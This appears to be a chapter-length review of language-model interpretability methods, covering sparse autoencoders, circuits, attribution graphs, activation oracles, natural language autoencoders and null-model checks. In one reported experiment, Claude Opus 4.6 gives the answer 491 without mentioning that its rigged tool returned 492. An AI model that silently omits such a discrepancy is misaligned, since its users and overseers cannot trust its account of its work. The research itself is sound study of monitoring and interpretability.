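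The ordinary method described one latent in a Gemma 2 model as being about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. All four descriptions revised after the tests mentioned informal French, which the first had missed. For another latent, descriptions with quite different meanings kept scoring about equally well, and the system reported that the latent had more than one meaning.

The overall figures are less convincing than these cases. A revised description came first for 64% to 83% of latents, depending on the language model used. But the original description competed against four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agents that used GPT-4o mini scored below that, and the 83% comes from only 60 latents. A fairer test would compare only the original and final descriptions, on texts that influenced neither.

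The same system can search for latents as well as describe them, but the search is top-down because it needs prompts that someone has already grouped by language or topic.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested how well agents carry out such a search. Each of ten agents received a concept, such as Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and had to find the latent that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agents could write texts and measure activations, but they could not steer the model. The evaluators then steered with the chosen latent, and another language model judged how much more of the concept appeared in the output than with no steering or with steering in a random direction.

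| | Best agent | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (0 is chance, 100 is perfect separation) | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering (0 is no gain over the controls, 100 is the largest possible gain) | 31.47 | 57.75 |

The agents could not run causal checks, so the low steering scores mostly show that a latent can respond to a concept without having much effect on the output. Some of the experts' latents also came from a public list of latents that steer well, which gave the experts an advantage on this measure.

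The Portuguese task shows that a latent can respond to a language without steering the model into it, and can steer well despite responding weakly. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a latent that responded weakly to Portuguese text but steered the model into Portuguese slightly better than the expert's latent did (88.8 against 85.0). Claude Opus 5 made a plainer mistake by submitting a latent that it had measured as less active on a Portuguese sentence (3.81) than on the English translation (4.50). Steering with that latent had no effect.

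Agents could also use this kind of evidence well. While looking for a latent for cats, Claude Opus 5 rejected a candidate because it fired more strongly on "Copycat killer" than on sentences about cats. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents can design good controls but often misread the results.

### Connecting parts into a circuit

A good description of every latent would still leave open how the network gets from its input to its output. Circuit studies try to answer that question for one behaviour at a time, usually in seven steps:

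1. Choose a task and write prompts that isolate it.
2. Write contrast prompts that differ only in the information of interest.
3. Choose a number that measures success.
4. Choose the kind of part to study, such as attention heads, neurons or latents.
5. Replace the values of parts, or the signals between them, with values from the contrast prompts, and keep those whose replacement changes the number.
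6. Work out what each remaining part does.
7. Test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour alone, and whether the model fails without it.

The 2022 study by Wang and others of indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small was the template for this work. In the earlier example, where Paul passes the salt to Anna, the measure of success is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Paul". Their circuit had 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups and named by hand.

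Duplicate-token heads detect that "Paul" has occurred before. Previous-token heads and induction heads together detect this by another route. S-inhibition heads then send the position signal described earlier, and name-mover heads use it to copy the other name. The remaining two groups were harder to anticipate. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Backup name movers do little in the intact model but take over the copying when an experimenter disables the ordinary name movers, so nobody could have discovered their role just by observing the model in normal operation.

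The fifth step took a lot of manual work until Conmy and others automated it in 2023. Their algorithm starts with every connection in the network and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along one connection at a time and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a date with a later year, the algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. People still had to define the task and interpret the result. According to Feldhus and Kopf, no method can yet write descriptions of arbitrary circuits automatically.

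How the task is defined also determines what can appear in the circuit. Suppose one attention head recognises that the sentence needs a person's name and raises the scores of "Anna" and "Paul" by 2 each. The difference between the scores stays the same, so the head is left out of the circuit, although without it the model might answer with a word that isn't a name. Contrast prompts that only swap the order of the names also exclude this head, because both versions of the sentence need a name and replacing the head's value with the one from the other version changes nothing.

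Circuit work is partly top-down for this reason. Even for a fixed task and measure, more than one circuit may fit the behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and neurons can be polysemantic, so a circuit made of them may be hard to interpret even when it is correct. In 2025, Ameisen and others built circuits from latents instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which connects the input tokens to the active latents and the latents to the output. With the attention patterns held fixed, the direct effect of latent s on latent t is

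A(s → t) = z_s × w(s → t)

where z_s is the value of s on this prompt and w(s → t) is the strength of the connection. If z_s is 3 and the connection has strength 0.5, then s adds 1.5 to the input of t. The researchers remove the weak connections, group latents that seem to do the same job, and test the simplified graph by changing the values of these groups in the original model. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot explain why the model attends to one word and not another.

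Lindsey and others applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in the same year. In one case the model had to continue a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They found that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had set out to show that it doesn't plan its rhymes. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, it wrote a line ending in "habit".

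The graph for 36 + 59 was also unexpected. One group of latents estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A top-down researcher who started from that method would have searched for the carried 1.

These are good examples of bottom-up work correcting an expectation, but researchers assembled and named the groups in the graphs by hand. Changing a group's value tests whether it affects the output, but the name may still be wrong. For example, a group called "planned rhyme" might contain latents that fire whenever a text mentions rabbits. Suppressing them would make the word "rabbit" less likely whether or not the model was planning.

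The published graphs also come from prompts where the method worked. Lindsey and others report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing.

In the more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph more narrowly, to check a hypothesis they already had from a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the experimenters had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The graph contained latents for "ends in 91" that were active while the model read the question, before it called the tool, and these outweighed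 the latents for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

### Turning activations into text

One of the two main tools of this kind is the activation oracle, a language model that receives another model's activations and answers questions about them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which researchers fine-tune a copy of the model under study with a small set of added weights and insert the activations into the copy's prompt in place of special tokens.

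To train an oracle, researchers need questions with known answers, which they get by controlling the text that produced the activations. If they tell a model to talk about quantum mechanics, they know the right answer to a question about what it is going to discuss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this reliance on known answers as the main weakness of the approach. It works only where researchers already know something about what the activations contain, and they have to hope that the oracle generalises to questions they can't answer.

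A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a written explanation, and a reconstructor, which has to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Both begin as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation comes from. Training has two stages:

1. In a warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 summarises passages of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
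2. The verbaliser then writes explanations z of new activations h. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with a high reward more likely, where

reward = −‖h − R(z)‖²

and R(z) is the reconstructed activation. The reconstructor trains at the same time to make its error smaller.

The warm start explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the second stage raises this to 60% to 80%. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts the design with SAEs, whose latents researchers label later by inspection. This design uses English text in place of the latents, so it needs no later labelling.

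Human concepts still enter through the warm start, which trains the verbaliser to write explanations like Claude's summaries. The reward does not require readable text, and in some early runs without the warm start, the explanations degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. After the warm start, the explanations kept the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings through the rest of training.

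The explanations do contain information that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, and the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. Steering changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". Part of this effect could come from the edit making the word "mouse" more likely in general.

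A second experiment avoids that objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common, and it worked better than steering with a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" appears in the answer, so the edit probably changed what the model represented about its situation.

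Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model represents but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read explanations of its activations than when it read the original text.

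### Why a fluent description may be wrong

Both tools are language models, which can write plausible text about almost anything. This problem is worse for an activation oracle because the question suggests an answer. If someone asks whether the model believes that a user is Russian, the oracle can guess from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move their oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

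Even a correct answer may not come from the model's internal reasoning, because an oracle might recover the original text from the activations and answer as any reader of that text would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, say this confound makes oracles hard to evaluate, and also list invented and vague answers among the current problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that the answers are plain sentences that don't show how certain the oracle is.

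*Activation Oracles* (2025) includes a small test of whether an oracle can detect the subject model's errors. Qwen3-8B described the film *Her* and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle marked three statements as doubtful, two of which were wrong. But asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its accuracy worked about as well.

A natural language autoencoder also invents details, even though it has no question to guess from. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser described the text as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general claims about a text's subject were right more often than specific ones, and that most false claims were still related to the subject.

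The reward helps explain this. If the general subject accounts for 60% of the variance in an activation and the name of a particular chronicle for 0.5%, an explanation that gets the subject right and the name wrong will earn almost the full reward. The false name may even help, because it indicates to the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims from explanations, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing a false claim related to the subject did more damage than removing an unrelated false one. The differences were too noisy to use the reconstructor as a reliable check on individual claims.

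In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) argues that the problem lies in the training objective, which doesn't require an explanation to rule out false alternatives. He tested this on one published autoencoder, using its reconstructor to compare explanations. The reconstructor ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

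This second result is based on 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be no better than chance. The test also treats the verbaliser's original explanation as true. If the changed claim was already false, the judge had no reason to prefer the original, which would push the result towards 50%. Even so, the result is far below the perfect score on the easier test. An explanation can match its activation better than any other explanation and still contain false claims.

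Bazzani and Mossing found that more training does not always improve explanations. Early in training, the explanations became better at revealing the period of a book and the methods behind answers to mathematics problems, but then they got worse while the reconstruction continued to improve. A short final stage that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones made the explanations more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

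All these accuracy figures concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Investigators most want claims about what a model believes or intends, but nobody knows the error rate of such claims. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran one test of whether the tools help with these questions. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, they found that neither activation oracles nor natural language autoencoders improved predictions of how a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

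Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses and give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect that the model's training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

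## How a wrong expectation can pass its tests

The researchers who suspected that badly paired training data caused the Russian answers could check by searching the data. Most hypotheses about a network's internals can't be checked this directly, which makes the quality of indirect checks very important.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, interpret and remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. A weak test, which a hypothesis would probably pass even if it were false, is a separate problem and can mislead even a researcher with no stake in the answer. The two problems often occur together, because people who expect a result tend to choose tests that it will pass and to stop once it has, though a good test can still correct them.

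### Checking only the cases a hypothesis predicts

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. A typical guess was "even numbers going up by two", which people tested with triples such as 8-10-12. These always fitted, because the rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six people announced the correct rule without first announcing a wrong one.

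Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so no such triple could have exposed the mistake. The triple 1-2-3 would have exposed it, because it fits the rule but not the guess. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that trying cases that fit a guess is not always a bad strategy. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two, all below 50", then 60-62-64 would have fitted the guess and received a no. Such cases can reveal that a guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow.

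People who describe a latent from its top-activating examples run a similar risk. Suppose a latent fires on all Spanish text, and most strongly on football reports. The top 20 examples are all football reports in Spanish, so the researcher describes the latent as "Spanish text about football". If the researcher then tests this description on new Spanish sentences about football, the latent fires on all of them. It would also fire on a Spanish recipe, which would show that the description is too narrow.

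The top examples also cannot show that a description is too broad. Showing this requires texts that fit the description but do not activate the latent, like the French and Italian passages in the earlier example. A description can easily fit the examples and little else, as with the BERT neuron that seemed to have a different clear meaning in each text collection.

### How much a pass is worth

Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true before the test, a the share of true hypotheses that pass, and b the share of false ones that pass. After a pass, the probability is

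P(true | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose a test passes 95% of true hypotheses and 80% of false ones. If a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true before the test, passing raises that to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.400), or about 54%. If only 5% of false hypotheses passed, passing would raise it to 95%. Failing the weak test would be more informative than passing it, since the probability would fall from 50% to 20%.

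Repeating a weak test raises confidence in an expectation slowly. Going from 50% to above 95% takes 18 passes, and that assumes each test could fail independently of the others, which is not true of tests that share a confound.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. In the earlier example of a network that adds three numbers, the source (4, 5, 6) gave a weak test of the claim that a place holds x + y, and the source (2, 4, 7) gave a severe one against the listed candidates. A place that holds something not on the list could still pass.

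Researchers seldom know b, the probability that a wrong expectation passes its tests. They can estimate it by running the whole procedure on a null model, a system known to lack the claimed mechanism, and counting how often the expectation passes.

### Many looks at a network with nothing to find

In 2009 Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods common at the time. They found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had run a very large number of tests without correcting for how many they ran.

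A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one when there is no real effect. With a threshold of 0.05, 600 independent tests on pure noise give about 30 hits. If the tests are correlated, the average is still 30, but the hits come in clusters. Neighbouring layers of a network have similar activations, so a run of chance hits across several layers can easily look like a real effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00008.

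*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on BERT with random weights. The experimenters fed the network 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over the tokens, and split each layer's activations into principal components. They then tested whether each component correlated with the review being positive. Some components had p-values below 0.05, even though the network had not been trained. The correlations were weak, and the experimenters did not expect them to remain significant after statistical correction.

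A correction does not help when the effect is real but training did not produce it. A network with random weights still gives each word its own activation, so a probe can learn from the labels which words occur in favourable reviews. To detect this, the experimenters ran the same analysis on B random versions of the network and calculated

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

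With 100 random versions, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Even 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05.

They applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random versions in each:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | All layers much better | No layer reliably better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | All layers better | Only the middle layers better |
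| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia 160M | Much better, even at the word embeddings | Final layers clearly better |

In the geography task, the random versions kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The comparison therefore shows what the layers added to information already in their input.

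The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy on this task, however far above guessing, was poor evidence that BERT had learned to recognise sentiment. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment, and training may have added some of it. The test used 1,000 sentences and one way of averaging, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

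In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to bottom-up work. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. In one version they replaced every weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a token was repeated.

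A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a passage activate the latent. In the largest model tested, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version did better, which agrees with a 2023 study by Bricken and others that found such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

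The likely reason is that many latents in a random network fire on a single word, which makes them easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each latent's activation over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on four has 2 bits. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Researchers who defended SAEs made much the same point in reply, and added that trained models have latents that random ones lack, such as those for a token's position in the text.

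A random network can preserve structure from its input. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and only a few entries of z are active. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers are nonlinear, but toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random nonlinear layers may preserve or even increase this sparsity.

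The study is strong evidence that a high average score doesn't show an SAE has found something learned. It provides much less evidence about whether SAEs do find learned features in trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly state that they are not claiming SAEs fail to do so.

A second kind of null model keeps the network unchanged and randomises the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with SAEs whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a concept from a few latents (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on a test of causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), in which the experimenters swap latents to change one fact, such as the country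 a city is in, without changing others.

But these directions were less random than they sound. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value r. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f meets this condition for any unit vector f at right angles to r, and its similarity to f is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot within this limit. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE, and the causal editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another.

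The test that predicts a concept from a single latent gave the weakest evidence of learning. In one setting, completely frozen directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

### When several explanations fit

A trained network can beat every null model even when more than one explanation fits the evidence. Identifiability means that only one explanation fits the available evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether interpretability methods meet this condition in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list every circuit.

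Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true and the second is false, or the second is true and the first is false.

Méloux and colleagues started from the network and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so a researcher who had thought of only one would have found it confirmed.

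It is easy to see how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Suppose a neuron has these values:

| Inputs | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

To read the neuron as a logic gate, the researcher must choose a threshold above which it counts as "on". A threshold of 0.25 makes it an "or" gate, 0.5 makes it a copy of the first input, and 0.75 makes it an "and" gate. Each additional neuron multiplies the number of possible combinations, although the search rejects inconsistent ones.

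The total also depends on the definition of a different explanation. The method counts a circuit with a harmless extra connection as a new circuit, so some of the 85 probably differ very little. Two binary inputs also provide few observations that could rule out an explanation. But when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

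Nobody can repeat the full count on a language model, so we don't know how large the problem is there. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

Preferring simpler explanations does not always narrow them down to one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the input X, and the output is "A or B". A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. The two circuits are the same size, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so there is no reason to prefer either circuit.

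Interventions can distinguish the three circuits. If the experimenter sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B would output 0. The corresponding test on B rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both. Adding more kinds of intervention can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which intervention will distinguish the explanations.

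The choice between two explanations that predict the same behaviour may not matter for steering a model, but it does matter for deciding which algorithm the model runs, or what it will do in a situation where the explanations disagree.

### A confound that passed every correlational check

Some researchers try to make language models fairer by finding the attention heads that carry social bias and switching them off. Alam (2026) examined one such method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* The method uses questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. It labels a model's answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines to, then selects the heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

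Alam suspected that the scores reflected the length of the answers, because naming a group takes few words and declining to name one takes many. He scored the heads again by answer length, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the heads associated with unfair answers tended to be the ones associated with short answers. Four other correlational checks supported the same explanation.

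He then tried to break the link between length and fairness. He put the same 60 questions to the model under four prompts, two of them new. One of the new prompts asked for a detailed explanation and the other for a single short sentence, which produced the long unfair answers and short fair answers that the original data lacked. Across all the answers, the heads' score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

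| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with the "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Detailed explanation | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| One short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

If the heads tracked length, the correlation should not have disappeared under one prompt and reversed under another. The prompt the model received was the best predictor of the score, explaining 64% of the variance, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the label. The short-sentence and step-by-step prompts both raised the score, although their answers averaged about 10 and 384 tokens respectively. The detailed prompt, whose answers averaged about 165 tokens, lowered it.

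The consistent correlation with the label does not show that the heads measure bias, as originally claimed. Under the labelling rule, an answer can be labelled unfair only if it names one of the groups. Among the short-sentence answers, the label matched the presence of a group's name in 59 of 60 cases. These data therefore cannot show whether the heads respond to unfairness or to words such as "men" and "women".

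Switching the heads off did not make the models fairer. Switching off one set in Llama appeared to lower the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the outputs could no longer be classified, so the model was damaged. Switching off a different set did change the models' behaviour, so the procedure could detect an effect of this size.

The study has a single author, tested two fairly small models, and identified the heads using 60 questions, whereas the original method used 2,516. The prompts also differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, and the experiment does not show which of these the heads respond to. Its result about testing is more secure. All the correlational checks used data in which length and fairness varied together, so their agreement added little to what the first correlation showed.

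### Selective reporting and easy tasks

A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses on noise has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. If the paper reports only that analysis, a reader cannot correct for the other 19. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because it is natural to think that the analysis that worked was the one done properly.

Researchers can make a similar choice among random baselines. Alam switched off ten random sets of heads in Qwen, matched by layer to the selected ones. In the nine runs with usable output, the rate of unfair answers ranged from 64% to 100%. Switching off the selected heads gave 77.5%, close to the intact model's 76.2%. This would look helpful compared with the random set that gave 100%, but harmful compared with the one that gave 64%. According to Alam, earlier work on removing bias reported either a single random baseline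 or the best of several, which doesn't show how much the results vary between random sets.

The choice of task can have the same effect. Researchers reasonably begin with tasks that have short answers, clean templates and an algorithm that is easy to guess, but success on these tasks is a poor estimate of how often the method would work on ordinary behaviour. The published attribution graphs, for example, came from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the method gave satisfying results.

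Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known, and showed how much the difficulty of the test matters. Earlier tests of this kind had typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, and SAEs did well. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, a ratio closer to that of real SAEs. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

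Their test may also have been too hard because so many features were active at once. On average, 20 features were active in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, whereas a typical SAE in their Gemma experiments used 160 latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. The task was possible, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common, but the low figures are not reliable estimates for real models.

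A simple task may also permit more explanations than a difficult one. When Méloux and colleagues trained small networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A wrong hypothesis therefore has a good chance of fitting a network with spare capacity and one easy task.

### What each remedy can fix

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four faults. Estimation error comes from chance, including the choice of data, random seeds and uncorrected tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a direction but the network uses a circle. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth fault is measuring one thing and making a claim about another, such as treating a probe's ability to read a concept as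 evidence that the network computes it. The random BERT demonstration combined estimation error with this last fault.

No single remedy covers all four:

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Null models | The method finds explanations where no mechanism exists | Rival explanations of the trained network |
| Corrections for multiple tests | Chance hits among many tests | Real correlations with the wrong cause, and tests that nobody reported |
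| Rival hypotheses | Evidence that fits more than one explanation | Explanations that nobody has thought of |
| Severe tests | False hypotheses that pass easily | Alternatives that the test was not built to separate |
| Held-out predictions | Explanations fitted too closely to the original examples | Confounds that the new data share |
| Models with known mechanisms | The lack of a right answer for comparison | Differences between small artificial systems and large models |
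| Preregistration | Selective reporting and hypotheses changed after the result | A weak test that someone planned in advance |

Null models are the easiest place to begin, since many require no training of the network. Different null models test different things. Randomising every weight shows whether training contributed anything. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the layers shows whether the layers added anything. Shuffling the labels shows whether a probe could have memorised its examples. If a paper reports only the null model that its method beats most easily, the test is weak.

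Rival hypotheses and severe tests work best together. Alam's suspicion about length was a rival hypothesis, and comparing the two sets of scores seemed to confirm it. Only the new prompts tested it in a way that could fairly have shown it to be wrong. He recommends that researchers who identify a possible confound run an experiment that separates it from the concept, since a correlation can show that something is confounded without showing what the confound is.

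He also wrote down four predictions based on the length hypothesis before running that experiment. Two held and two failed. Because he had stated them in advance, the failures counted against the hypothesis. In formal preregistration, researchers also deposit the plan where others can compare it with the published paper. Psychologists adopted this practice after many published results in their field failed to replicate. It is better suited to testing a stated hypothesis than to early exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts early exploration from its requirements for the same reason.

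Researchers can count how often a method gives the wrong answer by testing it on models with known mechanisms, such as the transformers built by hand to test congruity. This is the most direct way to measure b. The result may not carry over to networks whose mechanisms nobody designed, because they may compute in ways that no builder would choose.

When several explanations pass all these tests, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set. For the network with two copies of its input, tested only on its ordinary behaviour, that means reporting that A, B or both could produce the output. Few circuit papers report their results this way, perhaps because a list of possible explanations is less satisfying than a single diagram.

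### Whether bottom-up work escapes the problem

Bottom-up work is partly protected from wrong expectations because the dictionary exists before anyone states a hypothesis about a particular behaviour, so the researcher cannot fit its directions to that hypothesis. The results can therefore surprise the researcher, as when the attribution graph for 36 + 59 contained no carried digit.

But the researcher still selects latents from the dictionary, and the larger it is, the more likely one is to match by chance. Suppose someone looks for a concept using 8 texts that have it and 8 that lack it. A latent that fires at random on half of all texts will match these labels exactly with a probability of 1/2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, so if they all behaved this way, about one would match perfectly by luck. Real latents fire less often and are not independent, but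 the calculation shows why a good match can mean little. With 16 texts of each kind, the expected number of lucky matches falls to about 0.00002, though adding more texts of the same kind does not remove confounds.

Expectations also influence how researchers name the parts. Joshi and colleagues compare this to topic modelling, where people gave meaningful labels to arbitrary groups of words that the method had found in a collection of documents. Someone who names a latent "deception" because it activates on stories about liars may later treat its activity as evidence that the model is deceiving its user.

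The choice of method also carries assumptions, such as that features are sparse or lie along straight directions. These are harder to notice than a hypothesis about a concept because they apply to every result. If a top-down researcher wrongly expects a truth direction, the mistake affects one claim, whereas wrongly assuming that features are sparse affects the whole dictionary. The null models of Heap and colleagues and of Korznikov and colleagues are useful here because they test the procedure itself, before anyone has named a latent.

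## Four systems studied from both directions

Researchers have studied four systems with both approaches for long enough to show what each approach contributed. Two are small networks with exactly defined tasks, a board game and modular arithmetic, so a wrong explanation is fairly easy to catch. The other two are the chess program AlphaZero and language models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow data, where nobody has a right answer to check an explanation against.

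### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. A new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called OthelloGPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, with no boards or rules. The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. It still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

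Li and colleagues expected that a network tracking the board would record whether each square was black, white or empty, so they trained probes to predict this. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, and at least 25.4% wrong on a network with random weights. They concluded that OthelloGPT represents the board in a non-linear form. They also adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction was a board with one disc changed, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

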